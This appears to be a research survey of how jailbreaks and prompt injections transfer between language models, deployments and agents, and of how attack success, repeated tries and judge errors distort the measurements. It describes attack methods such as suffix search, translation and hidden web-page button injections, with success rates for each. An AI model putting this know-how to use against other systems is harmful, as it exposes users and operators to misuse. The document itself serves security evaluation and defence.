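# Transfer of jailbreaks across model variants and deployments, and the cost of evaluating many instances

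## What transfers, between what, and how it is measured

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play, some encode it or translate it into a language with little text online, and some append a string of characters that a search program has found to work. Prompt injection is a related attack in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against the user's wishes.

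A jailbreak transfers when an attack found on one model, the source, also works on another, the target. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) point out that a malicious user can prepare a jailbreak on a model with downloadable weights and then use it at once on a closed commercial one, but that transfer remains inconsistent and hard to predict. Transfer also matters to defenders because a safety test of one system is good evidence about another if both are vulnerable to the same attacks, whereas attackers and testers have to start afresh on each system if the attacks differ.

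### What can differ between two instances

An instance is one deployed system as one user or customer encounters it. It consists of a model and whatever the operator has added around it, and two instances can differ in either part.

Variants are models whose weights differ because of how they were trained. The differences can begin in pretraining, the long opening stage in which a model learns to predict text. Two pretraining runs can use different data, or the same data with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A developer can post-train one base model (the model that further training starts from) more than once and get a slightly different result each time. A customer may then fine-tune the model on their own data, sometimes by training only a small add-on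 called an adapter. The developer may later replace the model with an update.

The deployment can change while the weights stay the same. Operators put a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, ahead of the conversation. They also choose decoding settings, which govern how the model picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) from its computed probabilities. The best-known setting is temperature. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, count both the system prompt and the decoding settings as part of the target. They write the response as $R = L(P;\phi)$, where $P$ is the prompt, $L$ the system and $\phi$ its configuration, so a new system prompt or temperature makes a new target.

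Many operators add filters to their models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes filters that run before the model and read only the prompt from filters that run after it and read both the prompt and the response. Running after the model improves detection but uses more compute, since the model has already generated a response that the filter may discard. Filters also make transfer harder to study, because an attack that succeeds against the model but is blocked by a filter looks, from outside, much like an attack that the model refused. A comparison between a bare model and a commercial product mixes up these two cases.

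### Two attackers

Which number describes transfer best depends on who is attacking.

A misuser has access to an instance and wants it to do something it should refuse. They can repeat or reword the request, see each response, and need to succeed only once. Transfer is convenient for this attacker but not necessary. A ready-made jailbreak saves work, and rehearsing on another model avoids drawing attention to an account.

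A hijacker wants the attack to work on instances that other people use. Typically, the hijacker plants a prompt injection on a web page for any visiting AI agent to read. The hijacker does not see how the victim's system responds, may not know which model variant it runs, and may get only one attempt per victim, so the attack is useless unless it transfers. Someone who posts a jailbreak online for strangers to use is in much the same position.

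Cai and colleagues separate black-box attackers, who can only send prompts and read outputs, from white-box attackers, who hold the model's weights and can run it themselves. An attacker with only black-box access to a closed model can use a transfer attack, which means developing the attack with white-box access to an open model and then sending the result to the closed one.

### Attack success, carry-over and joint success

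The most common measure in this literature is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or of harmful requests that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Counting attempts and counting requests can give very different results, and Chouldechova and colleagues complain that the name doesn't make clear which is being counted. They find that most published rates count requests, which they call goals, and that a request counts as successful if its attempts satisfy the study's rule for combining them. If the rule is "at least one success in fifty attempts", the rate can be high even though nearly every attempt failed.

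Transfer involves two systems, so it needs a two-way count. Suppose a tester tries 100 attacks, once each, on a source and on a target, and gets these invented results:

| | Succeeds on target | Fails on target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on source | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Fails on source | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The carry-over rate is the share of attacks successful on the source that also succeed on the target (20 of 40, or 50%). The joint success rate is the share of all attacks that succeed on both (20 of 100, or 20%). A researcher could therefore correctly report from this experiment either that half of the jailbreaks transfer or that a fifth do.

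Papers use both measures. Cai and colleagues define a prompt as transferable if it induces harmful behaviour in both the original model and the new one, so a rate based on this definition is a joint success rate. *SEMA* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks that take several turns of conversation, runs only the prompts that succeeded on the source against the target and averages over repeated runs. This is a carry-over rate, though the paper calls it "transfer attack success rate".

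Carry-over depends on which model is the source, but joint success does not. Swapping source and target in the table changes carry-over to 20 of 30, or 67%, while joint success stays at 20%. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured carry-over for prompt injections against web-browsing agents, as the share of tasks hijacked on a source model that were also hijacked on a target. Injections that had worked on GPT-5 carried over to other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that had worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model in that test. The paper's explanation is that the injections that work on the most robust model are roughly a subset of those that work on weaker ones. If they were an exact subset, carry-over from the robust model to a weaker one would be 100%, and carry-over in the other direction would be the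 attack success rate on the robust model divided by the rate on the weaker one. So a large difference between the two directions may reflect how robust each model is more than how similar they are. An attacker can still develop an attack against the most robust agent available and expect it to work on weaker ones.

Carry-over also needs to be compared with how often attacks that failed on the source succeed on the target. In the table, 10 of those 60 attacks (17%) succeeded on the target, so attacks that succeeded on the source were about three times as likely to succeed on the target as attacks that failed there. If half of all attacks had succeeded on the target regardless of their source result, carry-over would still have been 50%, but the source result would not have helped predict the target result. Someone who tested only the source would also have missed the 10 attacks that succeeded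 only on the target.

Angell and colleagues draw ten responses to each prompt and average the judge's scores on the source into what they call the jailbreak's strength, instead of sorting the source's results into successes and failures. They then measure how well strength on the source ranks the prompts that succeed on the target above those that fail there. Their statistic, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success outranks a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It uses more of the data than a yes-or-no count and does not depend on how often attacks succeed on the source. However, it does not measure how often they succeed on the target, which is what a hijacker cares about.

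### One response per prompt is not enough

In the table, each attack either works or does not. This is a simplification, because language models normally sample their tokens at random, so a model can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model's responses to the same request differ in whether they comply. Larsen sent 876 plainly harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and a language-model judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model he checked this on, a single response agreed with the verdict of the full set 92.5% of the time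 (98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1). These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat, because a change from refusal to partial compliance counts as instability, and much of the instability was in requests for copyrighted text, which the models seem not to treat consistently as harmful.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the problem but does not remove it. In Larsen's data, 5% to 12% of requests still changed label across seeds at temperature 0, partly because arithmetic on graphics chips is not perfectly repeatable and partly because the judge's labels were inconsistent. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran two commercial models at temperature 0 through their public interface, repeating 20 harmless prompts ten times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%. Different wording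 does not necessarily mean the model changed its decision about whether to refuse, but experimenters cannot assume that a repeated prompt will get the same answer.

It helps to give each attack, on each system, a probability $p$ of succeeding in one try. Three quantities then go under the name of success:

- mean success, which is $p$;
- success in any of $k$ tries, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ if the tries are independent;
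- success in all $k$ tries, which is $p^k$.

A prompt that works on half of single tries has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries, and a 0.1% chance of working on all ten. The 99.9% figure applies to a misuser, who can keep asking, while the 50% figure applies to a hijacker who gets one try at each victim. The chance of success on every try matters to someone who needs the attack to work on demand.

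Monteuuis and colleagues open with an example of how two success rates can be confused. A user takes a published attack method with a reported success rate of 80%, generates a jailbreak with it, and finds that the prompt works in 5 tries out of 10. The 80% is the share of requests on which the method succeeded against a closed model with a guardrail, while the 5 in 10 is how often one prompt worked on an open model. The two figures are compatible because a method can succeed on 80% of requests with prompts that each work half the time, provided that it gets several attempts at each request.

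The number of tries per request can account for most of the reported difference between two jailbreak methods. Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier study that reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for a method that only varies decoding settings and 31% for a well-known method that optimises a suffix. The 89% came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

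They then reran the decoding experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, with 100 harmful requests, 49 decoding configurations and 49 responses for every combination. The single-response success rate stayed at about 20% in every configuration except those with the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random, because the chance of success was spread differently across requests. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate is 20% for both one try and 49. If every request instead has a 20% chance on each try, the single-try rate is the same, but over 99.99% of requests are expected to succeed at least once in 49 tries. Higher temperatures moved the models part of the way from the first pattern towards the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given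 try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which made at least one success more likely over 49 tries.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, put this into a formula. If the per-request probabilities follow a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then for large $N$ the rate of success in any of $N$ tries is approximately

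$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent $\alpha$ governs how fast risk grows with persistence. It is small when many requests have a success probability close to zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, an attacker has to quadruple the number of tries to halve the share of requests that still hold out. A tester who fits the curve to a modest sample can estimate the risk from a persistent attacker without paying for all the tries. The estimate is only as good as the assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it covers independent tries, not an attacker who learns from each refusal.

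Repeating a harmful request can work without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests in their original wording. None succeeded when the model responded once to each. With 100 responses to each request, at a popular tool's default temperature of 0.8, a language-model judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal manual check found about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% on Llama 2 7B by repeating 160 plain requests 50 times each at the extreme temperature of 2.0. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier evaluation had scored 88% on the same model, though under a different judge. All of these are small and mostly old open models, and the rates should not be assumed to apply to current commercial ones.

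Rankings of attacks can flip for the same reason. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna 7B. A fictional-scenario template was allowed one response per request and scored 32%, while an attack that rewrites the request over several rounds was allowed up to 25 and scored 64%. When each was allowed five responses, the template scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses does not fully explain the reversal.

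An attack's success rate also varies with its own settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object that papers tend to report only an attack's best configuration. They propose also reporting the gap between the best success rate and the mean over all configurations tried, and the share of requests for which at least one configuration succeeded.

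All of this also applies to carry-over. If an attack works on the target 10% of the time, the expected carry-over is 10% with one try on the target and 99.5% with 50, so a carry-over rate is close to meaningless unless the number of tries is reported with it.

### Attacks that worked once

Randomness is a particular problem when a study selects attacks by their success on the source, as it must to calculate a carry-over rate. Some of those attacks will have succeeded by luck, so on average the selected attacks will do worse when tested again, even if the "target" is the same model.

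A small example shows the size of the effect. Take 100 attacks on one model, 50 with a success probability of 0.9 and 50 with a probability of 0.1. One try each yields about 50 successes, 45 from the strong half and 5 from the weak half. Retest those 50 on the same model and about 41 succeed. The model has a carry-over rate to itself of 82%. In general, if $p_s$ and $p_t$ are an attack's success probabilities on source and target, one-try carry-over is

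$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[p_s\,p_t]}{\mathrm{E}[p_s]}$$

with averages over attacks, and for a perfect copy of the source this becomes $\mathrm{E}[p_s^2]/\mathrm{E}[p_s]$. That falls short of 100% unless every attack either always works or never does. A researcher who measured 60% carry-over to a different target in this example should report a loss of 22 points against the retest, not of 40.

Allowing more tries in the search makes the distortion worse. If each attack gets ten tries on the source model and is kept if at least one succeeds, nearly all the strong attacks qualify, but so do about 33 of the 50 weak ones. A single retest of the kept attacks on the same model then succeeds only 58% of the time. Much apparent transfer failure may come from attacks that are unreliable even on the source, and a reader can tell only if the study retested them there.

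Monteuuis and colleagues compared keeping an attack after one harmful verdict with keeping it only after ten in a row. The stricter rule raised the share of attacks that passed ten further verdicts by 12 to 30 percentage points. It also discards marginal attacks, which is a drawback for a transfer study because these may behave differently on a new target.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner method in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They drew 20 responses from each model to each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts to test whether the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model also worked on another. They chose that tenth using half of the first model's responses and scored the first model on the other half, so that chance successes during selection would not inflate its score. The transfer ratio is the second model's average score on those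 prompts divided by the first model's average on the second half of its responses, and a ratio of 1 means no loss. For comparisons over all prompts, they also correct the correlation between two models for sampling noise. The method needs repeated responses to each prompt, so it cannot be applied afterwards to a study that collected only one.

### The judge

Every rate so far depends on a judge, and judges disagree by more than most of the effects that transfer studies look for.

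The main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests and scored the results in three ways: by searching for refusal phrases, with a trained classifier, and with a language model following a written rubric. One attack translated the request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% by the phrase search, the highest of the eight attacks, 62.7% by the classifier, and 2.7% by the rubric, the lowest of the eight. When the researchers read one model's 50 final responses, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal phrase nor any help. The rubric was not always stricter than the classifier, since it gave the fictional-scenario attack a success rate of 37.3% and the classifier gave it zero. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to show which method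 was right, and they did not repeat the whole experiment, so they claim no statistical significance.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from attacks on four open models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. To save labour, however, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. This removed the easy refusals, so the same judges would look much better on ordinary traffic. This filtering doesn't undermine the finding that attacks tend to select the judge's false positives when they generate very many responses and keep the best one. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, with independent errors, will report a success for 39.5% of requests after 50 tries on each, even if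 the model never complied.

Judges also add randomness to the results. Monteuuis and colleagues ran four automated attacks on five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and used one of two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as the judge. They then collected repeated verdicts and counted an attack as successful only if every verdict was harmful. Going from one verdict to ten lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tried; one attack fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to 0, so it came from variation in the judge's verdicts rather than from unreliable jailbreaks. With the judge's temperature at 1 and ten verdicts required, another attack's rate fell from 86% to 32%. A judge at temperature 0 gives repeatable verdicts, but it can still make the same mistake every time.

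For comparisons between systems the worst case is a judge that errs at different rates on each. If $\alpha$ is now the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems that both fall to exactly half of all attacks, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. One measures 46% and the other 60%. The numbers work out if the judge catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on one system, and catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the other. Overall accuracy gives no warning of this, so they recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for every target and every attack.

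Judge errors affect transfer studies twice, because the judge both selects the attacks and scores the outcome. Suppose that 10 attacks in 100 work every time and the rest never do, and that the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures. It will pass 18 attacks on the source, half of which don't work. If those 18 are run on an exact copy of the source, and the judge's errors are independent of the first run, it will pass about 9, so the measured transfer rate is 50% even though the two systems are identical.

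Judging errors can also inflate measured transfer. Two closely related models may answer in nearly the same words, so a judge that misclassifies one answer will misclassify the other, and the models will seem to share a weakness that neither has. Chang and colleagues worried about this in their own results, so two of them labelled 1,200 responses by hand, without knowing which model had produced each one, to check their findings without relying on the judge.

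## Transfer between separately developed models

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues brought prominence to the idea that one jailbreak might work on many unrelated models. They used a search program with access to the weights of open models to find suffixes, strings of mostly meaningless text that make a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Meade, Patel and Reddy write in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) that suffixes found on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco also worked on GPT-3.5 and other models not used in the search, which led people to believe that such suffixes were universal.

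Meade and colleagues tested that belief on 13 open models. They repeated the search on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco, finding three suffixes for each combination and allowing up to 24 hours for each suffix. They measured how much a suffix raised the share of 25 harmful requests that a model answered. Six of the 13 models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference optimisation, a form of post-training that uses comparisons between better and worse responses. The average gain was zero on three of those six. The suffixes had some success on MPT-7B and Guanaco 7B, which were trained only on example answers, but failed on OpenChat 3.5, which also had no preference training for safety. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put less weight on these two results because OpenAI may have patched the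 models or added filters.

Searching on the preference-trained models themselves did not help. Suffixes found on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. But the search also mostly failed on the models it was run on: suffixes found on Llama 2 13B raised that model's rate by only 4 percentage points on average. An attack that barely works on the model it was developed on cannot show whether that model shares weaknesses with another. Meade and colleagues claim only that this search method does not reliably find suffixes that transfer to most other models, and they leave open the possibility that such suffixes exist.

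Later work suggests that the 2024 results depended partly on the search method. In a survey titled *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 jailbreak methods against ten models. LLM-Adaptive, a stronger search-based attack, succeeded on 97% of requests to Llama 3 8B, which had also gone through preference optimisation. The attack ran directly against the model, so this figure is not a transfer rate, but it does mean that preference training alone is a weaker barrier than the 2024 results suggested. The same attack succeeded on 5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on none to o1-mini. Researchers have also become more interested in which pairs of models share jailbreaks, and why.

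### Models that represent harmless prompts alike

Angell and colleagues tested whether the similarity of two models predicts transfer between them. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 adversarial inputs. Every model answered every input ten times, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1. An attack's strength is its average score on the source model, and it counts as successful on the target model if the best of its ten scores reaches 0.5. Counting the best of ten describes the chances of a misuser, who can retry, better than those of a hijacker, who may get only one attempt.

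They measured similarity with harmless prompts only, which makes it cheap to compute. At each of its layers, a language model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, its activations. Angell and colleagues recorded the activations for 10,000 everyday instructions at a point four-fifths of the way through each model. For every prompt they listed the 100 others whose activations lay closest. An arrow from each prompt to each of its neighbours gives a graph $G$ for one model and $G'$ for the other, and the similarity of the two models is

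$$m=\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}$$

that is, the number of arrows in both graphs divided by the number in at least one.

For example, suppose four prompts ask for a bread recipe, a soup recipe, a sonnet and a limerick, and each model's graph has one arrow from each prompt to its nearest neighbour. In the first model, the two recipes point to each other, and so do the two poems. The second model's graph is the same except that the sonnet points to the bread recipe. The two graphs share three arrows and have five distinct arrows in total, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

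Because the formula uses only the lists of neighbours, it works for models whose activations have different lengths, and rotating or rescaling a model's activations does not change the score. With 100 neighbours among 10,000 prompts, two unrelated models would score about 0.005 by chance. Few pairs in the study scored above 0.5, the score two models get when they share about 67 of each prompt's 100 neighbours.

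For every pair, Angell and colleagues then calculated how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target (the area under the ROC curve), averaging the two directions. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Dissimilar pairs varied a lot, and in some of them strength on one model still predicted success on the other well. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, transfer rose more steadily with similarity, but that subset contains only six models (15 distinct pairs), and three are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. The researchers also picked the layer depth at which similarity predicted transfer best, which may make the relationship look stronger than it is.

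Some jailbreak strategies work better than others on nearly every model, and some harmful requests are easier to get answered. These two patterns are enough to explain why a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another in some pairs of dissimilar models.

A common cause, such as developers using similar safety data, could also explain the link between similarity and transfer, so Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the target model's answers to harmless requests. This raised the similarity score, in one pair from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then transferred better to the target than before, in all three pairs and at every cut-off for strength they tried. A weaker target cannot explain the gain, because the target stayed the same. Shared safety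 data cannot explain it either, because the imitator was not trained on the target's responses to harmful requests.

This is good evidence that similarity causes transfer, but the refusals included in training to preserve the imitator's own safeguards may also have increased transfer. If they made the imitator harder to break, only the better attacks would still have counted as strong on it, and those attacks would do well on any target. Training a model on the refusals alone would show how large this effect is. Transfer also did not follow the similarity score closely as training went on, which the researchers attributed to measuring similarity at a single layer.

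### Pushing a model away from refusal

A similarity score for two models does not show what a jailbreak does inside them. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied this for suffixes. They built on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal depends heavily on one direction in a model's activations. To find that direction, researchers average the activations for a set of harmful prompts and subtract the average for a set of harmless ones:

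$$v=\bar a_{\text{harmful}}-\bar a_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding the refusal direction $v$ to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting $v$ makes it less likely to refuse harmful ones. The dot product of a prompt's activations with $v$ therefore gives a rough measure of how strongly the prompt triggers refusal. Ball and colleagues use the term "suffix push" for the amount by which a suffix lowers this number. If a request scores 10 on its own and 4 with the suffix attached, the push is 6. They also measured how far each suffix shifts the activations at right angles to $v$.

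They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model. When they put the features into one regression, the push was the strongest predictor of success on three of the four models. On Vicuna, the request's own score along the refusal direction mattered more. A suffix made for one request was not much more likely to work on a request with a similar meaning than on an unrelated one.

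Ball and colleagues mostly analysed transfer between requests on a single model. For transfer between models, they analysed only Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For suffixes found on Llama and tried on Qwen, a one-standard-deviation increase in push was associated with about 3.8 times the odds of success, with the other features at their averages. From Qwen to Llama, so few suffixes worked that no feature had a statistically significant effect.

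An experiment on Llama 3.2 gives some support to a causal interpretation. When the researchers changed the suffix search to favour a larger push, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but it fell below 1.4% when they favoured the push too strongly. The gain is small, and this result also comes from a single model.

Together with the work on similarity, this suggests that a suffix found on one model can push a second model away from refusal only if the second model processes it in much the same way, which is more likely if the two have similar representations. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and one pair of small models is weak evidence for how suffixes transfer between models in general.

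### From robust models to weaker ones

Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to break than Qwen, worked on Qwen much more often than Qwen suffixes worked on Llama 3.2. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports the same asymmetry. Injections that had worked on GPT-5 transferred to other models about twice as often as those that had worked on DeepSeek-R1.

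All six agents received the same 630 injections, once each. Of these, 80 worked on GPT-5 and 273 on DeepSeek-R1. Based on the published percentages, 71 worked on both, which is 89% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 but only 26% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. The two transfer rates differ only because DeepSeek-R1's total is more than three times GPT-5's.

Comparing the overlap in successful injections with chance shows whether the two agents share weaknesses. If success on one agent were independent of success on the other, about 35 injections would have worked on both ($80\times273/630$). Twice as many did. For GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 72 injections worked on both, against about 16 expected by chance. Both pairs therefore share a good deal of vulnerability. This measure is the same in both directions of transfer.

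Injections that work on a model seem to transfer well when few injections succeed against that model, whether because it has good defences or because it is incompetent. Only 17% of injections worked on Llama 4 Maverick, the second-lowest rate after GPT-5's 13%. Maverick may have escaped some injections because it was a poor agent, since it completed only 22% of ordinary tasks when not under attack. The injections that worked on it also worked on the other five models 70% of the time on average, the second-highest transfer rate after GPT-5's.

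A tester cannot check only the agent that is hardest to hijack, even though a hijacker can concentrate on that agent. Of the 273 injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, 202 failed on GPT-5, so testing GPT-5 alone would have missed those 202.

The benchmark used a fixed set of injections that nobody tailored to a particular model. Tailored attacks might exploit one model's quirks and fail on others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers that case through a public competition that the company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models and working in 44 simulated settings, for example as a medical clerk or a calendar assistant. The participants tried to make the agents break their rules, either in conversation or by prompt injection. About 1.8 million attempts produced more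 than 62,000 successes.

The organisers then replayed successful attacks from each model on the others. Attacks worked best on the model they came from, but many also worked on other models. Those found on a robust model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to work on many others, while o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were vulnerable to attacks from most sources. Transfer was also high between models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude models were the most robust in the competition, so weak targets cannot explain the transfer between those two.

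Two features of the competition may exaggerate transfer. First, OpenAI's o3, another source of widely effective attacks, was added late, when participants already had attacks that had worked on other models. The attacks that succeeded against o3 may therefore have been transferable from the start. Second, when an attack took several turns, the replay gave the target the earlier conversation, including the source model's replies, so the target could start from a history in which an assistant had already begun to cooperate. A misuser who can edit the conversation history could arrange this, but a hijacker who plants text on a web page usually could not.

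The organisers also turned 4,700 of the attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. With one attempt per setting, the attacks made the agents break their rules in 20% to 60% of settings, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on the two models from outside the competition. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents.

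### Some kinds of attack travel better

The type of attack matters as well as the pair of models. Xu and colleagues generated jailbreaks with their 13 methods on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) and tried them on three targets (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). Their transfer success rate is the share of all these prompts that worked on the target, including prompts that had failed on the source, so it is neither carry-over nor joint success. Dividing it by the method's success rate on the source gives what they call the transfer ratio. (Chang and colleagues use the same name for a ratio that covers only the prompts that did best on the source.) The averages for eight of the methods were:

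| Method | What it does | Transfer success | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | searches using the model's token probabilities | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| PAP | rephrases the request persuasively | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | hides the request inside another task | 32.3% | 0.43 |
| PAIR | has a second model rewrite the request repeatedly | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| Multijail | translates the request | 19.2% | 0.95 |
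| DrAttack | splits the request into parts | 11.4% | 2.62 |
| BON | makes random changes to the text | 4.1% | 0.42 |
| CipherChat | encodes the request | 3.7% | 0.14 |

The two columns rank the methods very differently. LLM-Adaptive had the highest success rate on the targets even though it lost more than half of its success in transfer. Persuasive rephrasing lost only a tenth. The first column matters more to a hijacker, and the ratio matters more to someone who wants to infer one model's weaknesses from another's.

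A ratio above 1 means that the prompts worked better on the targets than on the model they came from. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source has better safeguards than the target, so a prompt that fails on the source can still work on the target. The agents showed the same asymmetry, but the comparison here also includes failed attacks. DrAttack's ratio of 2.62 is inflated because the method succeeded on only 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the four sources, and dividing by so small a number produces a large ratio from modest success on the targets.

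Encoded requests transferred worst, possibly because a model has to decode the request before it can comply. A small target model may resist such an attack only because it doesn't understand the request. If so, the less capable model is safer in this case, which is an exception to the usual direction of transfer.

Xu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks using persuasion or disguised tasks transfer widely because they exploit weaknesses most language models share. These methods make requests look harmless, and models from different developers all tend to help with tasks that look harmless. This explanation is plausible, but the averages are weak evidence for it because they combine unrelated models with related ones, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, where we would expect more transfer anyway.

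### Explaining the overlap

Some attacks transfer because the target is vulnerable to almost anything. This explains the ratios above 1 and part of the competition's results, but not all of the overlap between web agents. Of all the injections, 43% worked on DeepSeek-R1, compared with 89% of those that had worked on GPT-5. If DeepSeek-R1 were simply vulnerable to injections in general, the two figures would be about the same.

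The extra overlap could still come from the attacks instead of the models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* used some injections that asked the agent to click a button and others that asked it to click a link. On the same email task with three models, buttons succeeded 46% to 66% of the time and links 6% to 9%. Buttons also made up 77 of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5, and 191 of the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1. If two agents both click buttons more readily than links, more of the same injections will work on both than chance predicts, even if the agents have nothing else in common. A tester could check for this by calculating the expected overlap separately for buttons and links.

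However, differences in attack strength cannot fully explain transfer. If they did, jailbreaks should transfer about as well between dissimilar models as between similar ones. Angell and colleagues instead found weak transfer only where similarity was low, and they could increase transfer by making models more alike. Their results are the best evidence that shared representations matter in addition to strong attacks and weak targets.

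Separating shared representations from shared training data is much harder, because a model's data shapes its representations. Developers draw on much of the same public text, and some train their models on the outputs of other developers' models. The imitation experiment does not separate the two, because the imitator was trained on the target's answers to harmless requests. It does show that two models can come to share more jailbreaks without sharing any examples of how to handle harmful requests.

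A model trained to imitate another model's answers does not necessarily inherit its resistance to jailbreaks. Meade and colleagues trained the base model of Llama 2 7B on answers from the Llama 2 7B chat model. On five sets of plain harmful requests, the imitating model gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time on average, and the chat model never did. But the suffix search broke the imitating model within its first few steps, while the chat model resisted for much longer. Similar behaviour on ordinary prompts, or even similar refusals, therefore does not show that two models will resist the same attacks.

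## Transfer across updates and deployment settings

Providers keep changing a system after they release it by replacing the model, rewriting the system prompt, compressing the weights, adding filters or connecting the model to new tools. Any of these changes can stop an old attack from working, and some can make a previously failed attack succeed. Replaying old attacks on the changed system shows how many of them still work, but not how hard it would be to find new ones.

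### New releases in the same family

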